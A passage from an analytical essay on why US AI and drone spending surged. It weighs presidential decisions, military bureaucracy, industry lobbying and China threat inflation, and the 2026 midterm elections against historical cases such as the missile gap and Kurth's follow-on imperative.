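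The 2027 request is a sharp increase however AI spending is defined. About $46 billion of the AI money is for an "AI Arsenal" of government-owned supercomputers in secure data centres, with extra commercial capacity when needed. Research on AI methods would get $2.2 billion, probably the closest match to the older totals. If Congress approved all the AI and drone money, and the large companies spent the trillion dollars that Fitzgerald expects, the government's share of American AI investment in 2027 would be about 12 per cent instead of 8. The 12 per cent figure overstates the yearly share, because the Arsenal money would last several years.

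Most of the autonomy money is also new and temporary. The request includes $39.2 billion that depends on a reconciliation bill. Without it, autonomy would get $14.8 billion, 10 per cent more than the Pentagon requested for 2026. That increase looks like routine growth, though the comparison is rough because the 2026 figure may itself include some one-time money.

On 7 January 2026, before the war with Iran began at the end of February, President Trump said that the 2027 military budget should be $1.5 trillion instead of $1 trillion. His statement, which the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) quotes, refers to "very troubled and dangerous times" but not to a particular rival. In April the Department of the Air Force (2026) told Congress that its request addressed shortfalls the war had revealed, and the Associated Press' *US military pushes for boost in 2027 spending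 on drones* (2026) also linked the proposed drone spending to weapons used in the war. The war may well have changed what the Pentagon planned to buy, but Trump had already called for a very large increase.

The official case for the AI Arsenal relies more on China, but only in general terms. In it, the Department of War lists deterring China as one of four main aims and says the supercomputers are needed "To win the AI arms race", but doesn't cite a particular Chinese programme. Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026, which called for an "AI-first" force, put at least as much weight on the speed of American commercial innovation as on China. The jump is much too large for bureaucratic momentum to explain, but its timing fits a presidential decision better than a reaction to a new Chinese move.

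### New money beside the old programmes

Budget officials had practical reasons to ask for temporary money. According to Breaking Defense, acting comptroller Jules Hurst said that the Pentagon has more time to spend reconciliation funds and that they suit technologies that change quickly. The arrangement also avoids a fight with the services, because none of the $102.5 billion for new technology and autonomy in the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) has to come out of the ordinary budget for ships and aircraft.

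Most of the services' favoured programmes are growing too. The 2027 request raises spending on air power by 26 per cent, to $102 billion, and would buy 85 F-35 fighters, up from 47 in 2026. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that the Pentagon did propose to reduce or end funding for the E-7A radar plane and for Black Hawk and Chinook helicopters. But drones and AI would mostly add to crewed aircraft rather than replace them. A government that believed drones had changed warfare as much as Hegseth says might be expected to cut more of the aircraft that drones are supposed to defeat.

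Temporary money puts the new organizations at risk. Myers (2026), in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*, reports that the command's start-up funds depend on the reconciliation bill, whose passage is in doubt. Hegseth has described the roughly $50 billion he wants as a one-time investment, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*. But the $53.6 billion drone request includes $4.3 billion for institutional systems and personnel, who will still need pay after the drones are bought. The Senate Appropriations Committee, in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, also calls for steady yearly increases for drones and other priorities, saying that one-time cash alone would not achieve its aims.

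These plans allow a test of bureaucratic momentum if Congress passes the bill. If the autonomy budget fell back to around $15 billion a year once the money ran out, that would mean the surge had created little momentum. If the budget stayed near its peak although no rival had done anything new, the command would probably be part of the reason.

### When organizations resist new technology

Bureaucratic politics can also make a buildup smaller. Halperin's theory implies that a service will neglect a technology that threatens its essence, and uncrewed aircraft threaten the role of pilots. In 2008 the defence secretary Robert Gates complained that getting more surveillance aircraft to Iraq and Afghanistan had been "like pulling teeth" because people were stuck in old ways of doing business. The navy tested an experimental combat drone on aircraft carriers in 2013. In 2016 the Pentagon changed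 the planned successor from a surveillance and strike aircraft into a tanker, the MQ-25, whose main job is to refuel crewed fighters. The 2027 budget slides list the MQ-25 among the major autonomous programmes, so even spending on autonomous systems can support the traditional role of pilots.

Military AI programs have often moved slowly since then. Replicator delivered hundreds of drones by its deadline in August 2025, not the thousands Hicks had promised, according to press reports. In 2026 the Senate Appropriations Committee complained of a "lagging pace" in buying innovative technology and of slow learning from modern battlefields. Resistance by the services is one possible reason. Others are that companies had trouble producing enough drones, purchasing rules are slow, and commanders have good reason to test software that can make fatal mistakes.

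This evidence makes it harder to estimate what the United States would have spent without China. If the services are reluctant, civilian leaders need a strong argument to persuade them, and they can point to a dangerous rival. In that case, the Pentagon might have spent much less on AI without China, even though its own organizations shape most of the programmes. Similarly, civilians around McNamara pushed harder for MIRV than the services did.

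### Ideas from below and the Energy Department's laboratories

People lower down in a military service can still invent things when its leaders are resistant. *Issue-area and foreign policy revisited* (Evangelista 1989) compares American and Soviet weapons and finds that American innovations tended to start from below and Soviet ones from above. Evangelista's book *Innovation and the Arms Race* (1988) describes the American process in five stages. Scientists or military officers propose an idea, build support among colleagues and then promote it more widely. An outside event then gives them an opening, and senior leaders endorse the weapon only after that.

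Small nuclear weapons for the battlefield took this route. Scientists, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, discussed them in the late 1940s, but the army showed little interest. Its staff college taught a course on future warfare in 1947–48 that covered atomic weapons, but nothing in the syllabus suggests that students discussed using them to support troops in battle. Supporters got their chance with the Korean War, and by the spring of 1952 the United States had secretly placed some of the weapons in Britain. Evangelista sees a similar pattern in Reagan's "Star Wars" missile defence plan of March 1983. Weapons designers at the Livermore laboratory in California had pressed for such defences, and by March 1982 funding for missile defence had risen by 57 per cent in a year. In both cases American scientists already had the idea, and the Soviet threat helped them win support for it.

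Pentagon AI only partly fits this pattern, because senior civilians launched Maven, Replicator and the new command. The technology did come from below, but mostly from companies outside the government.

The Energy Department's laboratories fit this explanation better. When the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, its weapons laboratories began checking ageing warheads by computer simulation, which required ever larger supercomputers. The work was needed, but it also kept the laboratories busy after the Soviet Union collapsed. Scientists from the laboratories held meetings on AI for science in 2019 and published a long list of proposed research in 2020. In 2024, as its previous big supercomputing project was ending, the department proposed a large AI programme called FASST. A Senate bill would have authorized $2.4 billion a year for it, but Congress did not pass the bill.

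Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The order directed the Energy Department to link the laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data and use them to train AI for research. It compared the task's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project and described a race for global technology dominance. The mission resembles FASST, which suggests that the race helped advance a plan the laboratories already wanted, much as the Korean War helped the supporters of battlefield nuclear weapons. But the order itself provided no money, and FASST shows that an ambitious plan from the laboratories can fail to win funding even when politicians worry about China.

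The newest civilian body is the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced on 4 October 2026. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Clayton leads it, while Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026) reports that he shares the lead with Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. Other members include the Pentagon's technology chief and the head of the government's personnel office. Trump told the task force to coordinate federal work so that America "continues to lead the World" in AI, and to protect Americans' interests. It is too new to have a budget history. Its members also run other agencies and may use it to defend those agencies' programmes, but it will add to the buildup only if it gets its own money or persuades the agencies to spend more.

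## Industry pressure and the use of the China threat

Agencies and armed services buy most of their equipment from companies, which have their own reasons to want a buildup. A company can press for a particular contract, and it can also promote an alarming view of the rival country, which helps to justify contracts, subsidies and lighter regulation.

### Production lines that need orders

In *Why We Buy The Weapons We Do*, Kurth (1984, first published in 1973) tested four explanations against the major weapons decisions of the Kennedy, Johnson and Nixon administrations. The proposed causes were Soviet actions (strategic), competition inside the government (bureaucratic), politicians seeking votes (democratic) and the needs of industry (economic).

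Kurth added his own version of the economic explanation, which focuses on particular factories. He argued that a large aerospace production line receives a new contract at about the time its old one runs out, a pattern he called the follow-on imperative. Lockheed's plant in Marietta, Georgia, for example, finished building the C-141 transport aircraft in 1968, just as it was starting work on a larger transport, the C-5A. Without the new order, Lockheed would have had to lay off thousands of trained workers, and few other plants could build aircraft of that size. Georgia's senator Richard Russell also chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee.

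Under the bail-out imperative, the government gives a contract to an arms maker in financial trouble. General Dynamics lost more than $400 million on its airliners around 1960, one of the largest corporate losses up to then. In November 1962 McNamara gave it the contract for the F-111 fighter-bomber, although the military evaluators preferred Boeing's design. McNamara said the General Dynamics version would save money because its air force and navy models had more parts in common. This is plausible, so it is hard to prove the contract was a rescue. The F-111 also fits the follow-on imperative, because the company's Fort Worth plant was just finishing the B-58 bomber.

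The pattern of follow-on contracts could have a more ordinary cause. A company whose factory is about to fall idle has spare workers and a strong reason to bid low, so it might win a fair competition. Keeping production lines open may also serve the public interest. The Heritage Foundation's *Maintaining the Superiority of America's Defense Industrial Base* argues that skilled workers who leave the industry are difficult and expensive to recruit back. The follow-on imperative explains who gets a contract, and when, better than it explains how much the country spends, because Congress could keep the same factories open with small orders or large ones.

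Kurth found that his own explanation did not easily fit the MIRV programme, for which strategic and bureaucratic causes seemed more plausible. He concluded that no single theory explained how the United States buys weapons, and recommended using several.

### A large contractor that the government let go

Curtiss-Wright's decline suggests that Washington does not always protect its big suppliers. The company was once the second-largest manufacturer in the United States, making aircraft, engines and propellers. The air force ordered its F-87 jet fighter in 1948 but cancelled the order that October in favor of a Northrop design, and the company sold its aircraft business. *The Jetmakers*, a history of the industry, dates this exit to the end of the "profitless forties". The engine division lasted longer, but it lost ground to General Electric and Pratt & Whitney as jets replaced piston engines.

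Eugene Gholz (2000) tested the theory of a military-industrial complex against the separate histories of the company's three divisions. Many analysts had adopted the theory because the list of top aerospace suppliers changed so little from year to year, but that list is poor evidence because it leaves out the firms that failed. Gholz compared the theory with three others: the technological imperative, free-market competition, and a "bureaucratic-strategic" explanation, in which military organizations buy what suits their own view of strategy. The last of these fitted the company's history best.

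This is only one company, and it left aircraft manufacturing when the country had more than a dozen other aircraft makers, so losing it did little harm. The industry later became much more concentrated. The Heritage Foundation says the number of major defence firms fell from more than 50 to six during the 1990s. Gholz gave industry more weight in this later period. In *Defense Monopoly* (1999), Sapolsky and Gholz wrote that the major firms' political leverage kept the market from deciding how the industry should shrink. Kurth's imperatives should therefore be strongest when the government has few other suppliers.

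### Follow-on contracts and bail-outs in AI

Defence technology firms most closely resemble Kurth's aerospace companies. Palantir, which makes data-analysis software for armed forces, has won Pentagon contracts worth up to $10 billion, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI systems, received a $249 million deal in 2022.

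Software has no production line to fall idle, but a customer may find it hard to leave a supplier once thousands of staff have learned to use its product. When Google declined to renew its Project Maven contract in 2018 after employees protested, the Pentagon found other suppliers. Palantir became the main one, and the Pentagon now seems to depend on it. The Pentagon raised the ceiling on Palantir's principal Maven contract from $480 million in 2024 to about $1.3 billion in 2025. The increase looks like a follow-on contract, although more military commands had started using the software and may simply have found it useful.

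At the start of 2024, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all opposed military use of their AI. Within a year all four had changed their positions. *How Big Tech Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Bombs* (2026), an article in the socialist magazine *Jacobin*, attributes the change to the prospect of lavish Pentagon funding. But the contracts that followed were small relative to the largest companies' spending. In July 2025 the Pentagon offered Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI up to $200 million each, about 0.2 per cent of Google's capital expenditure that year. A wish for influence in Washington, or real concern about China, may have mattered as much as the money.

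The nearest AI equivalent of a bail-out is a federal guarantee of debt. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that such a guarantee could make it cheaper to borrow for AI infrastructure. After criticism she said that OpenAI was not seeking a government "backstop". Sam Altman, its chief executive, said that the company did not want guarantees for its data centres and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that made bad decisions. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bail-out, saying that the country had at least five major developers of frontier models, so others could replace one that failed. The air force could likewise do without Curtiss-Wright because other companies could replace it.

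OpenAI was still seeking other public help. The month before, it had asked the White House to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres and servers. A tax credit costs the Treasury money even if the company prospers, while a loan guarantee may cost nothing unless the borrower defaults.

Sacks's argument is strongest if companies fail one at a time. Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026) reports the Bank's warning that AI debt is adding to risks across the financial system. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one place more likely to spread. If several borrowers got into difficulty together, a government with no particular concern about China might rescue them to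 protect lenders, and officials could still cite China to defend the decision.

The US government has already supported one struggling technology company on national-security grounds. In August 2025 it agreed to take a stake of about 10 per cent in the chip maker Intel, which had lost $18.8 billion the year before. Most of the $8.9 billion investment was grant money already awarded but not yet paid. Intel is the main American-owned company trying to manufacture the most advanced processors, so it was much harder to replace than one AI developer among five.

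### How domestic interests can inflate a threat

Threat inflation means presenting a rival as more dangerous than the evidence supports. In *Myths of Empire* (1991), the political scientist Jack Snyder explained how it can succeed even in a country that would be better off without it. He was studying why great powers expand too far, but his explanation also applies to arms buildups.

He begins by noting that the gains from a military programme go to a few groups, while the costs are spread over everyone else. A ten-year, $10 billion contract costs each of 150 million taxpayers less than $7 a year. Hardly any of them will take the time to examine the contract, but the company that hopes to win it can pay for analysts, advertisements and a Washington office.

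The groups that gain also tend to know more about the subject than the people who pay. A navy has the best information about foreign navies, and outsiders find it hard to check what admirals tell them. In Snyder's account, such groups use this advantage to spread strategic "myths", such as the claim that a rival will soon be too strong to resist. Some eventually come to believe these myths themselves.

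Groups can also trade support, and the combined result may be more extreme than any of them wanted. In Germany before 1914, the navy and heavy industry wanted a battle fleet, which alarmed Britain, and landowners wanted grain tariffs, which angered Russia. Each side backed the other's programme, and Germany made more enemies than it would have with either programme alone. Snyder thought democracies usually limit this problem, because voters harmed by such policies can remove a government and a free press can challenge the myths used to justify them.

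AI companies have an unusually large information advantage over officials because they build the systems that officials are trying to understand. Oxford Political Review's *Private Sector Firms Are Telling the Stories* (2025) observes that governments treat the heads of AI companies as impartial experts because of their positions, despite the obvious conflict of interest. But officials do not always believe them. Transformer cites a New Yorker report that in 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most mental work as well as people.) One official concluded that the claim about China "was just being used as a sales pitch".

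The costs of AI investment fit Snyder's theory less closely, because shareholders and lenders pay for most of it and can refuse. Other burdens, such as weaker privacy rules or less safety testing, are spread across the public, much as Snyder describes. His theory is therefore more useful for explaining AI regulation and government contracts than why Microsoft builds data centres.

### Who promoted the race with China

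*When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, is the most detailed account of how the technology industry has used the idea of a race with China. This qualitative history traces who promoted the idea from 2017 to 2025, what they wanted from the government at the time, and which policies followed. Liu's article in Transformer sets out the main cases.

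American concern grew after July 2017, when China's government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Companies soon began to cite China when they faced regulation. In 2018, during hearings about Facebook's misuse of personal data, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that strict rules on technologies such as facial recognition would cause America to fall behind Chinese competitors. A photographer captured his notes for the hearings. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, quotes their answer to calls for breaking up Facebook: "break up strengthens Chinese companies".

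In 2021 a trade group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook argued that proposed competition laws would harm national security. Twelve former senior defence officials then signed a letter making a similar argument. According to the AI Now Institute, a Politico investigation found that all twelve had ties to organizations linked to or funded by large technology companies. This is close to Snyder's mechanism, because the officials' authority came from knowledge that most readers lacked.

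Defence technology firms used the China threat to ask for more spending. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, warned a House subcommittee that China was spending three times more than the United States on AI. The day after Trump's second inauguration, Scale AI ran a full-page newspaper advertisement under Wang's name, telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt as chairman and Robert Work, who had set up Project Maven, as vice-chairman. Other members included senior people from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google. In its final report, in March 2021, the commission warned that China's plans and progress "should concern all Americans". It called for closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial AI companies, much more public money and tighter controls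 on exports of chip-making equipment. When the commission closed that October, Schmidt founded a privately funded successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project, with the same aims.

The commission asked for $8 billion a year for AI research at the Pentagon by 2025 and $32 billion a year for civilian AI research by 2026. The actual budget requests for those years were $1.8 billion and $2.8 billion. The commission largely got the export controls it wanted. One of its members, Jason Matheny, later worked in the White House and helped lay the groundwork for the restrictions of October 2022. The commission therefore had more success with a policy that would cost some American companies sales than with funding that would have benefited the industry.

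OpenAI's March 2025 submission to the Trump administration, which had asked for advice on its AI Action Plan, is the clearest case of a company using the China threat to support many requests. Transformer reports that the submission mentioned China more than 30 times, including in every policy proposal. OpenAI presented competition with China as a reason to build data centres faster, use more AI in government and relax copyright limits on training data. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes the submission's warning about "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Google's submission described a "global AI competition" whose outcome would depend on policy.

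The plan that Trump published in July 2025 proposed much of what OpenAI wanted, including fewer regulations, faster construction and more government purchases of AI, but not the copyright change. However, Trump had revoked President Biden's order on AI safety on his first day in office, and Vice President JD Vance had attacked "excessive regulation" in Paris a month before OpenAI's submission. The administration already favoured several of the company's requests, so the overlap does not show that OpenAI influenced the plan. Similarly, Trump's postponement of the executive order on AI safety in 2026 suited companies that opposed new rules, but they did not necessarily cause it.

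The history is convincing about how often companies used the argument and how well it suited their interests. It is weaker on the argument's effects, because it does not compare these cases with a full set of requests, including those that cited China and failed. Officials also used the argument themselves. As defence secretary in 2019, Mark Esper invoked China to persuade reluctant technology companies to work with the military. According to a summary by the British International Studies Association, a 2026 article finds that the American government's own narrative about AI centred on winning the race, or at least not losing it. Companies may have adopted this language because officials were already using it.

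Some advocates had no obvious commercial interest. Transformer describes how two research organizations, RAND and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, influenced Biden's chip policy. Both received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes. The article discloses that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder. People who feared that the first country to develop AGI would dominate the rest could want to hold China back without expecting to profit.

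### Companies that wanted opposite things

Members of the industry have disagreed about selling chips to China, which suggests that they are not using the China threat for a common purpose. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has called for tighter export controls and warned that China could overtake the United States economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first. Nvidia, which sells the chips, called the controls "misguided". The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group whose members include Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, also resisted stronger controls.

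Nvidia had designed its H20 chip to comply with the earlier restrictions. In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence to sell it to China, and Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion, mostly for stock it could no longer sell there. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) cites the charge as a visible sign that the licensing rules disrupted the market. The administration reversed itself in July, which Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) attributes to personal lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who argued that America was better off if China depended on American chips. Security experts and former officials from Trump's first administration called the reversal "a strategic misstep".

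Trump then arranged for the government to receive 15 per cent of the revenue from H20 sales. In December 2025 he agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the much stronger H200, with 25 per cent going to the government. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* takes the H200 sales as a sign that the United States is not consistently racing. A government mainly concerned with staying ahead would presumably have kept its best available advantage.

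These decisions are strong evidence that a company can influence policy, but they do not fit a simple story of threat inflation, because Huang's lobbying made the government less restrictive towards China. Huang also argued that the sales would help beat China by keeping Chinese developers on American technology. The argument about beating China is almost too flexible to be useful, since Anthropic and Nvidia used it to support opposite policies.

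Phenomenal World describes a wider split between security officials, who regard China as an enemy, and business leaders, who also regard it as a market. The two groups had agreed as long as export controls seemed compatible with profits. In March 2025, when the administration asked for advice on its AI strategy, no major technology company suggested giving China access to the best American hardware. But even Schmidt, who had done much to publicize the threat, wrote in 2022 that separating the two countries' technology industries should not go so far as to harm American interests.

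Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is even harder to explain as industry capture. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use its AI, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger military systems. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026), a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026. The majority agreed that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). In August, a court in California had found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

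Few companies had done more than Anthropic to argue that China's AI was dangerous, but the Pentagon still tried to exclude it. Under Kurth's imperatives, one would expect the government to keep a leading supplier in business. The Pentagon could do otherwise partly because it had alternatives, such as OpenAI, which reached its own agreement for classified work as Anthropic's talks broke down. Anthropic's case therefore resembles Curtiss-Wright's more than Lockheed's, except that Anthropic had many other customers.

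Several AI leaders also supported a slowdown in 2026, which would be odd if they only wanted to use the race to sell more AI. The Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026) reports on a suit by chatbot subscribers, who allege that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an agreement among competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from competition law so that companies could discuss safety. Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for an exemption. In August, Zuckerberg instead called for steps that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

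A 2026 letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" the most advanced AI development. Such an effort would need China's cooperation, and the Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) calls it incoherent to support one while also wanting to deny China advanced chips, as Anthropic does. The two positions are hard to combine in practice, but they are not contradictory. Someone could believe that a lead over China would give American companies time to be careful, or that China would be more willing to negotiate if it were behind.

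The companies' support for a coordinated slowdown can also be read cynically, because a slowdown could protect those already ahead. They have not cut their spending while waiting for one, and Anthropic still has long computing contracts to pay for. But it would be strange for companies that depended on fear of China for their growth to want a slowdown.

### Benefit, exaggeration and influence

Critics of the race narrative often conflate three claims: that companies benefit from the China threat, that they exaggerate it, and that their pressure caused the spending. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

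Some companies benefit from the China threat. Palantir and Scale AI, which both sold AI to the Pentagon, argued that it should spend more on AI to counter China. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called in a widely read 2024 essay for a trillion-dollar expansion of computing and energy to stay ahead of China. He then started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres, and by 2026 it reportedly managed more than $1.5 billion. But the threat has also cost Nvidia billions of dollars in sales, so the benefit does not extend to the whole industry.

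The evidence of exaggeration is good for some statements and poor for others. Wang's claim that China spent three times as much on AI as the United States was very wrong for total spending, because American private investment was already many times larger than China's. It could be defended as a claim about government spending, depending on how one counts China's guidance funds. Wang picked the measure that made China look strongest, or at least did not make clear how much the comparison depended on the choice of measure.

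The exaggeration is clearest in claims that the Chinese government is racing to build AGI. Transformer points out that China's AI+ Initiative, its main plan for spreading AI through the economy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The government also has not tried to pool the country's computing power in one national project, as a serious attempt to build AGI would probably require. Ó hÉigeartaigh had gone further in an earlier essay, quoted by Amadori and colleagues, in which he called the US-China race largely a fiction and said that the real race to AGI was among companies based mainly in the United States.

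That may go too far. The heads of the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu have said they are pursuing AGI, and China's latest five-year plan mentions exploring paths towards it. Warnings about Chinese capability have also proved more accurate than warnings about Chinese aims. Abiri reports that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese systems fell from 9 per cent to 2 per cent in thirteen months.

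Pressure from companies is the least well-supported explanation for the spending, although lobbyists believe that mentioning China helps. The investor Marc Andreessen has said that policymakers who favour regulation change their tone when he brings up China, and Hashim told Responsible Statecraft that experienced lobbyists use the argument "because it works". Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer it is an "open secret" that attaching the word "China" to a proposal gets it done. But Andreessen and the lobbyists have an interest in seeming persuasive, and none of these remarks shows how often the argument fails.

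The China argument has failed on some major questions. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, after supporters warned that America would otherwise lose to China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Opponents of California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety, had more success. Andreessen's firm paid for a website that warned the bill would "let China take the lead on AI", and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. But Newsom said he objected because the bill covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of how they were used, and the industry had also made ordinary economic arguments against it.

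Even if the lobbyists won completely in such cases, their success would explain little of the buildup's size, because companies do not need to persuade anyone in government before they buy chips. Kurth's kind of pressure is more likely to be found in direct government spending, but the jump in the Pentagon's 2027 request followed Trump's call for a much larger military budget. Companies will compete eagerly for that money, but this does not mean that they caused the increase. To show that they did, a researcher would need to see how drafts of the programmes changed after meetings with suppliers. AI companies can also gain influence through election spending, but it is similarly hard to tell whether they changed politicians' positions or backed politicians who already agreed with them.

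Companies might also have won much of the same support without invoking China. A speaker in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race* doubts that rivalry drives most American policy and thinks people overuse the idea because it is simple. If lobbyists choose China as the most effective of several arguments, they could still appeal to jobs, economic growth and medical research without it. They would probably still get some support, but less of it, especially from the Pentagon.

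Finally, a warning can be correct even if the people giving it stand to gain. British aircraft makers profited from rearmament in the 1930s, but the German threat was real. Snyder's theory helps explain why a warning spreads and why it should be checked, but checking it requires evidence about the rival. Companies can also gain from playing down the threat. Nvidia earns money when U.S. officials worry less about Chinese AI, so Huang's reassurances need as much scrutiny as Wang's warnings.

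## Elections, jobs and growth in American AI policy

Companies can ask for contracts and lighter rules, but elected politicians decide whether to grant them. Politicians may favour a buildup because they can win votes by warning of a rival's lead, bringing jobs to their districts or strengthening the economy. But voters can also resist a buildup, as many did in the November 2026 midterm elections.

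### The missile gap of 1960

The rocket that launched Sputnik was designed to carry nuclear warheads between continents. American intelligence officials soon estimated that the Soviet Union might have 500 such missiles within a few years. In August 1958 Senator Kennedy warned of a coming missile gap, and he repeated the charge in his 1960 campaign against Richard Nixon, Eisenhower's vice-president.

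Eisenhower doubted that the missile gap existed, because U-2 spy planes had found few signs of Soviet missile bases. But he could not explain this without revealing the flights, and the planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the alarm by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. Kennedy was wrong about the gap, but he had some reason to worry when he first raised it.

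Satellite photographs settled whether the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. In September 1961 American intelligence estimated that the Soviets had 10 to 25 launchers, and the true figure was probably about four. The United States already had several dozen, as well as missiles on submarines. McNamara had told reporters in February that there was no gap in the Soviets' favour.

In March 1961 President Kennedy raised the planned number of Polaris missile submarines from 19 to 29 and doubled the capacity to produce Minuteman missiles. The force eventually reached 41 submarines and 1,000 Minutemen. Some of his White House advisers thought a few hundred Minutemen would be enough. According to the journalist David Halberstam, Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, answered that 950 was the smallest number he could take to Congress without getting "murdered". In *Politics and Force Levels* (1980),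 the Australian strategist Desmond Ball attributed the total more to pressure from the air force and Congress, and to Kennedy's campaign commitments, than to a calculation of what deterrence required.

The campaign helps to explain why Kennedy went so far beyond Eisenhower's plans even though he knew by then that the United States was ahead. It does not explain the whole force, since Eisenhower had started both programmes.

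### China as a campaign issue

Neither main candidate in 2024 ran on an "AI gap". Kamala Harris told the Democratic convention that America, not China, would win the competition for the 21st century, and mentioned AI in the same sentence. Trump said in a podcast interview that the United States had to take the lead over China. His party's platform promised to repeal Biden's order on AI safety, which it said hindered innovation. These were brief mentions in a campaign mostly about prices and immigration, and neither candidate proposed a large AI budget.

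Many voters would have believed a candidate who said that China was ahead in AI. Three times as many Americans say China is more advanced in AI as say the United States is, though many are unsure, according to a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey. But Pew's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that only 43 per cent consider American leadership in AI extremely or very important. Kennedy's audience feared a nuclear attack, whereas voters who think that China has better chatbots may not see much danger in it.

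In 2026 China came up mainly as an argument against slowing AI development. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that Trump resisted a slowdown because China might gain an advantage. He was using a rival to defend a government accused of allowing too much, whereas Kennedy had used the missile gap with the Soviet Union to attack a government for building too little.

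Challengers in several close races attacked the buildup. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown called his Republican opponent, Senator Jon Husted, "the face of data centers", and won. In South Carolina's Senate race, the Democrat Annie Andrews nicknamed Darline Graham "Data Center Darline", and won.

### What the AI industry's election money bought

The AI industry also spent more on Graham than on any other candidate in a competitive general election race. Two super PACs, political committees that may spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates, spent $4.8 million supporting her. All AI super PACs together spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

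Most of that money came from two opposing networks. Leading the Future, which began in August 2025 with about $100 million, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who each gave $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, together with his wife. Public First wants stricter safeguards on AI, and Anthropic is a major backer. Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

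The networks fought hardest over a Democratic primary for a House seat in New York. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law on the safety of advanced AI. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost. Leading the Future's spending may have helped defeat him, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

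After that the networks became more cautious. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated from election filings that they had spent $50.7 million in the primaries, but that by late October only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance observers told him the committees had realised how unpopular AI had become.

The election results were poor for the industry but are a weak test of its influence. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by AI and cryptocurrency committees lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. That count combines two industries, and Republicans did badly overall that night. In Florida, Public First's Republican arm spent $857,000 on Scott Singer, who lost to a Democrat whom Leading the Future had supported with a third as much.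 Most Republicans backed by either network lost, so the party's unpopularity probably mattered more than a candidate's position on AI.

The sums were also tiny for the industry. The four largest cloud companies expected to spend over $9,000 on capital investment in 2026 for every dollar AI super PACs spent on the elections. The companies could afford far more in 2028, although Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

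### Votes on weapons and local jobs

Political scientists have mostly found that ideology affects votes for a weapon more than the location of the factory that makes it, although journalists often cite the factory. Robert Bernstein and William Anthony (1974) found that senators' general views predicted their votes on missile defence between 1968 and 1970 better than party or economic benefit to the state. Richard Fleisher (1985) found much the same for the B-1 bomber.

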